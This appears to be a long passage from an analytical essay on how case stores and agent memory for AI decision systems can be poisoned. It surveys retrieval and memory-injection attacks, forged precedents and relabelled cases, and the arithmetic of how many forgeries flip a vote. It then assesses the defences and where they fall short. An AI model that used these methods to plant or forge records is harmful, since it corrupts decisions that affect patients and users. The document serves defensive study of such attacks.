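Written opinions can partly correct for courts copying earlier decisions. If the third court writes that it is only deferring to the first two, a fourth can discount its decision. A store that keeps only labels loses this information, so five "warn" labels might come from one independent judgement and four copies. Storing the language model's reasons won't necessarily help, because the model can write a fluent argument that looks independent for a decision it copied from the nearest case.

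### Which disputes become precedents

Precedents come only from disputes that somebody brings and nobody settles. In George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 model, both sides estimate how a court would rule, with some error, and a trial costs more than a settlement, so the parties settle if their estimates are close. The disputes that reach judgment are therefore mostly near the boundary, where the estimates are most likely to differ. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' share of victories tends towards a half, whatever the rule is.

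Ten years earlier Marc Galanter had described what happens when the stakes are unequal. An insurance company goes to court repeatedly, so it cares about the rule as well as the money. It can settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win. An injured person with a single claim has good reason to accept the settlement. The published decisions then come to favour the company even if every judge is fair.

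Some economists hoped that litigation would improve the law. Rubin and Priest argued in 1977 that inefficient rules are litigated more often, so courts get more chances to replace them. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the law needn't improve this way when litigants know the judges' leanings, because people then appeal when they expect a sympathetic court, and a good rule can attract as many challenges as a bad one.

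Doctors, too, ask an advisory system mainly about cases they find hard. If posts are spread evenly along the severity scale, six in ten fall in the gap at the start. If people submit only the doubtful ones, nearly all fall in the gap, and the boundary moves faster. A ward whose consultants favour warnings could also submit only the cases in which it expects the answer "warn" and deal with the others informally. Every record would be true, but the store would gradually move towards the ward's view.

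### Precedents that never existed

An honest court can also rely on a made-up precedent. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because it relied on two cases that didn't exist. A lawyer had apparently prepared the order, and the appeals court suspected that AI had invented the citations. In October 2025 two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI on error-filled orders that the judges had since withdrawn.

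The Georgia error was discovered because the other party appealed. At the hospital there is usually no opponent with a reason to check the citations. If the language model's draft cites an invented committee decision and the data guardian misses it, the system files the whole draft. The next model to retrieve that case will receive the invented decision as part of an approved record.

### Agents that store their own work

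The best measurements of self-made errors come from AI agents that keep a memory of past tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on networked devices. None of these tasks is a value question, and all have answers a researcher can check.

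Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four past examples for each task. The researchers varied only what the agent was allowed to add to its memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
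| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Whatever a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing, clearly so for the first two agents. Strict selection was best for all three. When a language model did the checking, the agent for patient records did much better than with a fixed memory, but the driving agent did worse, so a weak check can be worse than a fixed memory.

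When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents' output usually resembled the stored output too. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and it helps or hurts depending on whether the stored output was right.

A comparison run isolated the harm done by the driving agent's own past outputs. It used the same retrieved examples but replaced those outputs with the correct paths. The agent that used its own outputs did worse from the start, and the gap widened over time both when it stored everything and when a language model did the checking. Under strict selection the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than the version with corrected examples.

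A simple calculation shows how copying multiplies mistakes. Suppose that a system makes a mistake in a share $m$ of cases when it retrieves a sound precedent, and that a faulty precedent adds $c$ to that chance. If it stores everything, the long-run share of mistakes $e$ satisfies

$$e = m + c\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{m}{1-c}.$$

With $m$ at 10%, a fifth of all decisions end up wrong if $c$ is 50 percentage points, and half do if $c$ is 80 points, even though the system's own judgement is equally good in both cases.

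Deleting the first faulty record may not stop this, because its copies remain. Agents that also write general lessons from their experience have a further problem, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls error reproduction. The agent draws a bad lesson, acts on it, and then draws the same lesson again from the record of what it did. At the hospital, the system might note that any history of violence calls for a warning, recommend warnings on that basis, and later cite those warnings as support for the note.

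Wang and colleagues keep records of what happened, with the outcomes, and have the agent work out fresh guidance for each task instead of saving its lessons. Across several benchmarks, this method succeeded more often overall than the other memory designs they tested and needed the fewest calls to the model. The raw records can still be wrong, so the method prevents only one of the ways errors return.

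### More useful, less trustworthy

Checking answers before storing them doesn't protect qualities the check doesn't test. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with tasks in science, mathematics, coding and software tool use. The agents began with an empty memory and learned after each task only whether their answer was right. Nobody gave them harmful tasks or false records.

After each stage, the researchers froze the memory and gave the agent a separate trustworthiness test of 298 to 946 questions, depending on the field. The questions covered safety, robustness and privacy, as well as truthfulness and fairness where they applied. This test is closer to questions of value than anything in Xiong's study, although the stored records were problem-solving strategies rather than ethical decisions.

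The table shows the results for ReasoningBank, an existing method that saves reusable strategies. Accuracy is the percentage correct on the last set of tasks in each field, first without memory and then with it. Trustworthiness is the percentage of acceptable responses, first while the memory was still empty and then at the end.

| Model and field | Accuracy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | 42.3 → 51.3 | 80.2 → 79.9 |
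| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 35.3 → 78.0 | 55.0 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, tools | 56.8 → 62.4 | 77.5 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 84.0 → 83.3 | 46.2 → 39.5 |
| GPT-5.2, science | 63.0 → 66.0 | 81.3 → 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2, mathematics | 54.0 → 58.7 | 69.0 → 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2, tools | 48.6 → 44.8 | 75.8 → 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2, code | 83.3 → 82.0 | 84.6 → 84.4 |

Trustworthiness fell in all eight rows, while accuracy rose in five. Several of the declines are too small to mean much, and the largest, for GPT-5.2 with tools, came with a loss of accuracy. With a different memory method, both models became more trustworthy over the science tasks, so the decline is not inevitable. Qwen's mathematics results are the clearest example of an agent becoming far more useful and somewhat less trustworthy.

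Cheng and colleagues attribute this drift to the rule for which strategies to keep. A typical system saves any strategy that scored well on the task, even if it did so by a careless or unsafe shortcut. A hospital could make the same mistake by keeping every case in which the doctor accepted the advice. Doctors might accept advice because it was quick to carry out, and the store would fill up with precedents that favor convenience.

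Their own system, TAME, attaches two things to each record. One is a written warning about risks in reusing it, which a language model composes from a set of principles. The other is a usefulness score $Q$, which starts at 0.5 and changes each time the agent uses the record:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.2\,c\,(r - Q).$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $c$ is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the record contributed. A record that was fully responsible for a success goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

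TAME reached 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems with GPT-5.2, compared with 58.7% for ReasoningBank. Trustworthiness still fell in six of the eight combinations of model and field, but the average change was a loss of 1.1 points, compared with 4.2 for ReasoningBank. The warnings seem to have contributed little to the smaller loss. Without them, GPT-5.2's trustworthiness in the science tasks was 0.7 points lower at the halfway stage and no different at the end.

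## How are false precedents planted and retrieved?

The manager's six invented cases change a decision only if the system retrieves them for a real request and the language model then follows them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They attacked systems that answer factual questions, but the same conditions apply to a store of precedents.

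Let $Q$ be the question, $D$ the store and $R$ the answer the attacker wants. A planted text $P$ must satisfy

$$P \in N_k(Q,\ D \cup \{P\}) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{LLM}(Q, P) = R.$$

The second condition is that the model gives the answer when it reads $P$ alone. Zou and colleagues reasoned that such a text is also more likely to produce the answer when the model reads it among other texts.

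The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will almost certainly be retrieved but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and the other to support the false answer. With five such texts per question, their attack produced the wrong answer about 90% of the time in stores of millions of texts, and 97% of the time on one set of questions with 2.7 million genuine passages in the store. The attacker could not read the store or query the model, but had to know the question in advance.

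The conflict mostly disappears for precedents. A case record already contains a paragraph of facts, which resembles any later request with similar facts, and a label, which supplies the answer. The forger doesn't have to add anything to make the record match. Copying the facts more closely may also make the label more persuasive, since Yao and colleagues found that DeepSeek followed labels far more when the precedents were near-copies of the request.

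### Getting past a reranker

Many retrieval systems have a second filter called a reranker. This model reads the question and each candidate text together, instead of comparing two vectors computed separately, and passes on the best few. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reranking stops planted texts. They trained their rerankers only on unpoisoned material, planted five texts for each of 500 factual questions, and had the reranker choose five passages from 100 candidates.

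One of the older attacks tested was CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as out of date. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a small model, Llama 3 8B, gave the attacker's answer.

| Attack | No reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions addressed to the model | 67.2 | 2.4 |
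| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8 | 3.0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6 | 34.8 |
| New attack, reranker unknown | 91.8 | 63.0 |
| New attack, tuned on the reranker | 82.2 | 72.2 |

Part of the protection came from the researchers adding the question to every candidate before reranking, so texts that had copied the question lost their advantage. Their own attack relies instead on fluent, focused writing in the style of a reference work. The tuned version also changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. With only one planted text per question, it still succeeded 58.6% of the time on this set and 31.6% on another.

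These rates may overstate the danger to a stronger model. Even without an attack, Llama 3 8B answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly, so it often had little knowledge that could contradict the planted text. But a reranker is likely to be less useful against false precedents than against false facts, because it selects passages that are relevant and coherent, and a realistic case with the wrong label meets both criteria.

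### A single text that reports a change

Planting five texts takes more access than planting one, and repetition may attract attention. The earlier CorruptRAG attack used only one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one, but with a more elaborate story. The text describes the old answer as once accepted, cites invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities.

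ToxicRAG was tested on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 factual questions from each of three collections. The attack succeeded on 86 to 91% of questions in the first collection, 74 to 80% in the second and 61 to 63% in the third. PoisonedRAG, when also limited to one planted text, succeeded on only 30 to 46% in the first collection, even though its text ranked first in the search results for 90% of those questions, compared with 47% for ToxicRAG. A high rank was evidently not enough, and the text's content probably mattered too.

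The stores in these tests were tiny. In the first collection, the 100 planted texts were stored with at most 127 genuine passages, taken from an original 2.7 million. In the third, which had 9,139 genuine passages, the search returned a planted text for only 66% of questions. The results therefore can't show how well the attack would work on a web-sized collection. The hospital's store of 400 decisions, however, is closer in size to the test stores than to the web.

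In a case store, a story of this kind would be a forged overruling. The manager could add a note, rather than an invented patient, saying that the committee had reconsidered its early decisions to warn and now regarded them as mistaken. A model that reads this note beside three genuine "warn" cases may discount all three. Lu and colleagues used only questions with factual answers, so how well a forged overruling would work is unknown.

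### Three ways into the store

The simplest way to plant a false precedent is to write it directly to the store, as the manager does with the form for closed cases. Zou and colleagues mention company insiders as possible attackers, along with people who edit Wikipedia pages that a system later copies.

Few defences focus on the stage at which false material is planted. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe planting material before any search takes place, but only four of the 56 that mainly present defences work primarily by protecting the store. The survey assigned each study to one stage, so some of the other defences may also limit the damage from a poisoned store.

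An attacker who can't write to the store may be able to make the system do it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. For instance, the attacker asks a normal question about one patient but adds a remark that leads the agent to look up a different patient. The agent saves the question along with its own faulty reasoning.

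The attacker then asks again with a shorter remark, and the agent makes the same mistake because it now has the earlier record as an example. After several rounds the remark is gone, and memory holds an innocent-looking question with wrong reasoning attached, which the agent can retrieve when someone else asks something similar.

Dong and colleagues tried this on agents for online shopping, medical records and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They got the false records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning for 76.8% of the targeted questions. How well the attack works against a memory already full of honest records is a separate question. In their set-up, the agent uses the user's feedback to decide whether to keep a record, so attackers can approve their own false records. A hospital that saved every answer the doctor accepted would have the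 same weakness. If a data guardian reviews each draft, the attacker also has to get past that review.

The third way to plant a false precedent is to put it in material that the system reads while doing something else, such as web pages, emails and the output of software tools. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe how an agent comes to save such material. The agent may obey an instruction in the text to remember something, or it may have a standing policy of keeping whatever seems useful. It may also save a summary when a session gets too long, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time.

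Businesses already use this route for advertising. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), Microsoft's security researchers documented promotional instructions in real use that tell AI assistants to "remember" something, a practice they called AI recommendation poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) cites the report as a warning that one exposure can turn into lasting behaviour. These instructions resemble a slanted precedent more than a false date would, because a recommendation is a judgement about which option is better.

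Many memory systems extract and reword what they keep, which could destroy a planted text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, avoided this by linking the false content to a trigger phrase that looks like a name, because models tend to preserve names when they rewrite. Their attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. They point out that when a team shares a workplace assistant, one member's remarks can end up in everyone's answers. Some medical assistants also summarise consultations into records that several clinicians later read.

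### From saved text to changed behaviour

Getting a text into memory is only the first stage of an attack, and the benchmarks of 2026 measured the later stages separately. Dash and colleagues' MPBench has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. One kind, "False Precedent Insertion", plants a made-up record of a successful past task in the format of the agent's own memories. These precedents are ways of carrying out a task, such as handling files or email, rather than decisions about values, but they are the closest thing to a planted value precedent that any of these benchmarks measured.

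The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the agent had saved the false record, then opened a new session and made a related request. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

| False precedents | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Saved to memory | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Acted on later, if saved | 11.7% | 35.5% |
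| Saved and acted on | 3.7% | 26.0% |

MPBench's "attack success rate" is only the first row, so it can't be compared with PoisonedRAG's 90%. HERMES is the easier target because it saves to memory more freely and loads that memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw decides when to search its memory. A system that decides by precedent is closer to HERMES because it searches its store for every request. The figures could differ in real use because in many of the tests the agent received the attacker's material labeled as untrusted.

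Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed to catch hidden instructions. The most accurate one caught 84% of the attacks with tell-tale wording or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content, a group that includes false precedents.

MemoryDojo follows one poisoned tool result through a long series of tasks. It uses 155 such series, in areas including banking and travel, and tests five memory systems. The researchers plant an instruction in the first task and do not intervene again. In the results below, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and another model had refined the instruction in practice runs. The first three columns come from series within one area of work. For the last column, the researchers mixed the areas and first filled the memory with about 50 honest conversations.

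| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on, after honest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Graphiti saved some of the poison every time but returned it for under a third of later tasks, because its search returns extracted facts rather than the full text of past sessions. Most case stores return the full text, as A-MEM does. An honest history helped a lot because the planted instruction then had to compete with more entries. But even in the last column, the agent with Memora obeyed the instruction at least once in 45% of the series.

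The poison also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed the instruction could save a new record of having done so. With A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these later records. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make the instruction look like an established requirement or precedent. A false "keep confidence" case could similarly gain support if the system followed it a few times and filed the results. Those later cases would involve real patients and drafts that the data guardian had actually approved.

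In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false information by email and calendar invitation to five office assistants, each tested with four different models. The assistants saved it about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for hidden instructions, it flagged 85% of the messages written as commands but only 6% of those that politely described false facts.

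ExpeL, an assistant that stores past attempts at tasks, was the least likely to act on the false information, doing so 28 to 63% of the time depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats memories as examples and not as established facts. If so, showing old cases to a model as mere examples might offer some protection against false precedents, though it would also weaken the genuine ones. ExpeL was not safer in general, since it followed 92% of the plain instructions the researchers showed it.

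### Shifting an opinion

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and the attacks on rerankers all target questions with one correct answer. The memory benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent carries out a planted instruction. Two attacks from 2025 come closer to questions of value because they are designed to change which side of an argument a system takes.

*FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack on answers about controversial topics. The attackers could not see inside the system, so they used a stand-in for its retriever to work out small changes to a few documents that would affect both the search and the answer. These changes also worked on the real system. Across four subject areas, the opinions in the answers moved by an average of 50% in the direction the attackers wanted. This figure measures how far the text leans to one side, not the share of answers that changed from yes to no.

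*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends the attack from single questions to a set of related questions on a topic. A forger of precedents needs this breadth because nobody knows how the next doctor will describe a threatened former partner. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 64 attack studies involve attacks meant to work broadly, across questions or records that the attacker can't list in advance, but only two of the 56 defence studies deal with such attacks.

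Neither opinion attack used decided cases with labels, so they don't show how many decisions an attacker could reverse. A slight shift in opinion may reverse a close decision, but the tone of an answer can also change a good deal without changing its recommendation.

### True facts with a false label

The manager could plant a false precedent without inventing a patient, by taking a closed case in which the committee warned someone and changing the label to "keep confidence". Anyone who checked the record against the patient's file would find every fact correct.

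More evidence contradicts a false answer to a factual question than a false label on a past case. If a planted text names the wrong actor for a film role, the other passages contradict it, and the model may have learned the right name in training. The false label contradicts only the committee's own minutes, and beside genuine cases that went the other way, it looks like ordinary disagreement within the committee. The harm depends on the model. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the labels shifted some models by tens of points and had no detectable effect on others.

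Under the result model, a false decision forces more outcomes when the facts supporting it are weaker. But a committee that disclosed on very weak facts looks strange to anyone who reads the record. A forger can make a false label more believable by putting it on a borderline case, but it will then settle fewer cases.

### Near-copies of an expected case

A forger who knows roughly what the next request will be can write cases to match it. In the toy example with two numbers per passage, the request had the vector (3, 4), and the closest genuine case, at (4, 3), had a cosine of 0.96. A forged case at (1, 1) does better:

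$$\frac{3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 1}{5 \cdot \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.99.$$

The forger has guessed only roughly what the request is about, not its wording. If the request had been (2, 3), the forged case would still have scored higher than the genuine one, 0.98 to 0.94. Several forged cases with slightly different details can then fill most of the retrieval window.

Several near-copies that all support the same answer can be hard to tell apart from honest precedents, which also agree with one another. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called TRACE, which finds the words in each retrieved text that most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same words keep turning up across several texts. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of PoisonedRAG's attacks on factual questions.

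The problem with TRACE is its false alarms. It flagged 13% of ordinary honest results. When at least three honest passages supported the same correct answer, the rate rose to 39%, although this test used only 17 questions. Agreement among the nearest precedents is normal and desirable in a well-kept case store. With only two labels, the same label will often recur across five retrieved cases even if nobody planted them.

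### Genuine cases in a chosen order

An attacker can also influence a store without falsifying anything if the system keeps its own decisions as precedents. On the platform that scores posts for severity, the boundary starts at 5, halfway between an allowed post at 2 and a removed one at 8. An attacker who wants more posts to stay up can move that boundary by choosing which posts to submit.

The attacker submits a real post just below the boundary, waits for the system to allow it, and then submits another just below the new boundary. Each submission halves the distance between the boundary and the removed post at 8, so after $n$ posts the boundary is at approximately

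$$b_n = 8 - \frac{3}{2^n}.$$

Three posts bring it to about 7.6. Posts arriving by chance would seldom take it that far. The attacker can't push it past 8, because the original removal still stands.

To do this at the hospital, a ward would need to know roughly where the system draws the line, which it could learn by asking about hypothetical patients. It would also need enough suitable real cases, which a busy ward may have. The data guardian would see a series of accurate records, each with a decision very close to the last. Only the pattern of who submitted the cases, and when, would look unusual, and a store that keeps just facts, reasons and labels has no record of that.

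## How many false precedents does it take to change a decision?

If a program counts the votes of the retrieved cases, simple arithmetic gives the number of false precedents an attacker needs. Suppose that $a$ of the $k$ cases in the window vote for the winning label and $b$ vote for the other. The attacker gets $r$ false cases into the window. Each votes for the losing label and pushes out a case that voted for the winner. The count is now $a-r$ to $b+r$, so the decision stands as long as

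$$a - r > b + r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

If 11 cases in a window of 15 favor "warn" and four favor "keep confidence", half the margin is 3.5, so it takes four false cases to change the decision. Replacing three "warn" cases with false ones leaves the vote at 8 to 7, and replacing a fourth makes it 7 to 8.

This is the worst case for the store. A new case pushes out the case furthest from the request, which may already have been on the losing side. If the four "keep confidence" cases are the furthest of the 15, the first four forgeries replace them without changing the vote count, and the attacker needs eight. Someone who can relabel stored cases needs only four changes, because they can choose any "warn" cases in the window.

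The formula does not include the size of the store, so four forgeries change this decision whether they are 1% of the hospital's 400 cases or 0.0004% of a million. This is how PoisonedRAG could succeed with five texts per question among millions.

Genuine cases that closely resemble the request protect the decision. If eight genuine "warn" cases resemble the request more closely than any forgery does, they keep eight of the 15 places in the window, and no number of forgeries can outvote them. But if forged near-copies of the request rank above the genuine cases, forgeries can fill all 15 places.

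### Weighted votes and small windows

Some systems give closer cases a heavier vote. Let $W_a$ and $W_b$ be the total weights on the two sides, $w_p$ the weight of each planted case and $w_d$ the weight of each case it displaces. The decision then stands while

$$r < \frac{W_a - W_b}{w_p + w_d}.$$

If the 15 genuine cases all score 0.6 for similarity to the request and the forgeries score 0.99, the limit drops from 3.5 to about 2.6, so three forgeries are enough. If the genuine cases score 0.9, the limit is 3.3 and the attacker still needs four. Weighting by similarity therefore helps a forger most when the genuine cases are only loosely related to the request.

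With a window of one, the system copies the label of the nearest case, so a single forgery is enough to change the decision. The hospital's window of five isn't much safer on a close question. It holds three "warn" cases and two "keep confidence" cases, so one forged "keep confidence" case that displaces a "warn" case reverses the majority.

The effective window can also be smaller than it looks, because case law grounding counts only the cases marked as precedents. Say seven of the 15 are marked, five for removing a comment and two for keeping it. Two forgeries that pass as precedents change the decision if they displace two of the removal cases. If they displace unmarked cases instead, a third forgery makes it 5 to 5, and the closest case, which may well be a forgery, breaks the tie.

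### Proofs for nearest-neighbour votes

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound for any attacker who adds, changes or deletes up to $r$ records, whatever those records contain. Its version includes a term for ties, because a vote with an even margin can withstand one more forgery if a tie goes to the original winner.

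Earlier defences with such proofs trained many models on different parts of the data and had them vote. One bad record could corrupt several of those votes, but it corrupts only one in a nearest-neighbour vote. The researchers tested the nearest-neighbour method on images of handwritten digits, allowing the attacker to alter 1,000 training examples at will. The share of test images it provably still classified correctly was 22.9% higher than for one earlier method and 40.8% higher than for another.

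That result comes from a variant that counts every example within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of examples. This variant is better for a case store in one respect, because new forgeries don't push existing cases out of the vote. In the 11 to 4 vote, an attacker who can only add cases would need seven for a tie and eight to win.

In Jia and colleagues' tests, smaller windows gave better accuracy when nobody attacked, but their provable accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. The standard window in those tests held 5,000 examples, more than twelve times as many as the hospital's entire store holds.

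### When a language model reads the cases together

The voting bound doesn't cover a language model that reads all the retrieved cases in one prompt, because the model doesn't have to decide by counting them. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how often altered evidence fooled a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a fact-checking task. The rate was 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The differences between these figures are approximate, because one of the three methods of altering text rarely produced three altered passages. But there was no threshold below which altered passages had no effect.

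Sound records can still help by keeping false ones out of the prompt. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack, in which an ordinary user gets an agent to save false records, on an agent that answered questions about patient records. The attacker wanted the agent to look up the wrong patient whenever someone asked how long a particular patient's last stay in intensive care was. The researchers tried 50 versions of the misleading instruction, first with an empty memory and then with six sound records, two of them about the same patient.

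| Sound records at the start | Attacker's queries | Records retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent retrieved the records whose wording was closest to the new question. A planted record had to mention both patients, so sound records that mentioned only the right one were a closer match. Doubling the attacker's queries made no real difference, but retrieving more records let more planted material through. With GPT-4o-mini, planted material reached the prompt in 26% of attempts when the agent retrieved three records, in 50% when it retrieved five, and in every attempt when it retrieved ten, which was enough to include all six original records and all four planted ones.

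Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but that depends on what the records are about. A few close matches could do more to crowd out a forgery about a particular patient than a million records about other patients. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question, so its percentages are a rough guide at best.

A larger window therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of system. In a vote, it brings in more sound cases to outnumber a fixed number of forgeries. If genuine cases keep splitting 11 to 4, a window of 45 gives 33 to 12, and the attacker needs 11 forgeries instead of 4. When a model reads everything together, forgeries only have to be in the prompt, not in the majority, and a larger window lets in some that would otherwise have ranked too low.

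Adding more reliable text around a forgery may not help much either. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), an undefended GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of one set of factual questions correctly from ten retrieved texts, but 49% when the top text contained a planted instruction. With fifty texts, the figures were 71% and 44%.

### Turning the reading back into a vote

One solution is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers, so that a false passage can corrupt only its own answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called RobustRAG that does this. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote.

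Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts the keywords in the separate answers, discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Another combines the model's predictions of each next word.

When one of ten passages was false, RobustRAG was provably correct on 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 78 to 81% accuracy without an attack. On short-answer questions, its provable accuracy was only 26 to 38%. These minimums hold whatever the attacker writes in that one passage, and accuracy against real attacks can be much higher. On one set of questions with a provable accuracy of 38%, the system scored 72% against both attacks tested. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are false. RobustRAG took 1.2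 to 3.7 times as long per question as an ordinary system.

These were all factual questions. A store with two labels should be closer to the multiple-choice test, which had the stronger guarantee. Case law grounding already works in a similar way. But a model given one precedent at a time can't weigh two against each other, as HYPO does. If the model also tends to copy labels, as DeepSeek did in Yao and colleagues' tests, the result is little more than a vote among the stored labels.

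### Later defences

Shen and colleagues wanted the model to read several texts together again, after filtering them. Their system also gets a separate answer from each text, but then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of texts whose answers don't contradict one another, and the model writes its final answer from those. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies this way, another model gave them an average score of 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG. If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the filter removes all the false texts as long as they are fewer than half. If it makes occasional mistakes, the proof holds only when up to a fifth of the texts are false, and only for large windows.

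This filter is a poor fit for precedents because it treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. In a store with two labels, the largest set without contradictions is the majority side. The hospital's model would receive three "warn" cases but not the two in which the committee decided the other way. It would take as many forgeries to change the result as in a plain vote.

For windows of 50 texts, the researchers drew small samples that favored higher-ranked texts. The top text accounts for about 10% of the draws, compared with 2% if all were equally likely. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on one set of questions was 69% when the planted text ranked first, 79% when it ranked 25th and 77% when it ranked last. The researchers accept this weakness because search engine companies have spent decades making top positions hard to manipulate, but a case store that ranks by similarity lacks that protection.

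Two defences from 2026 look for a majority among the texts' numerical representations instead of their answers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each text changes a second model's internal state and discards the outliers. Its proof requires that fewer than half of the texts are false and that false texts have clearly different effects from sound ones. In tests with ten texts, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time when one or two were planted. When four or more were planted, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. A forged precedent with true facts and one changed word in its label might not be an outlier.

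*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of texts, and more than half of the possible groups must contain no planted text. A window of 15 has 455 possible groups of three. Two forgeries leave 286 of them clean, but three leave only 220, which is less than half. The 11 to 4 vote could withstand three forgeries. The method takes about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG in the same tests, and in some of those tests it cut attack success to 1%. Its proof limits how far an attack can shift the combined representation of the texts, but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

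*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) applies the majority condition to the search. It combines fragments of each document and favours documents that many combinations retrieve. This may help when only a few of a document's fragments are poisoned, but it is less likely to help against an invented case, because every fragment is false.

### Filtering without a guarantee

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses up to three filters on the retrieved texts before the model reads them, but offers no proof. The first sorts the texts into clusters with a second embedding model and keeps the largest cluster. The second discards any text whose opening nearly repeats the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. The third has a language model answer from memory and discards texts that contradict its answer. By default, the third runs only when the first two disagree.

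The researchers planted five texts per question and retrieved 50. Across three sets of factual questions, the filters cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%. Most of the reduction came from the second filter, which alone cut success on the first set to 4%. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, success on that set was 32% with the first two filters. Running the third filter every time reduced it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. After the researchers tuned RobustRAG, it did about as well against the simple attack, but it needed more than 30 model calls per question.

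Two of the three filters would probably do little to protect a case store. A forged case record doesn't need to repeat the question, so the second filter has nothing to detect. The third depends on what the model already knows, and no model learned this hospital committee's decisions in training. On ten questions about events too recent for the model to know, the third filter let everything through. The remaining filter, clustering, still let 33% of attacks succeed when used alone. It also fails when the system retrieves few texts. With only five, attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time.

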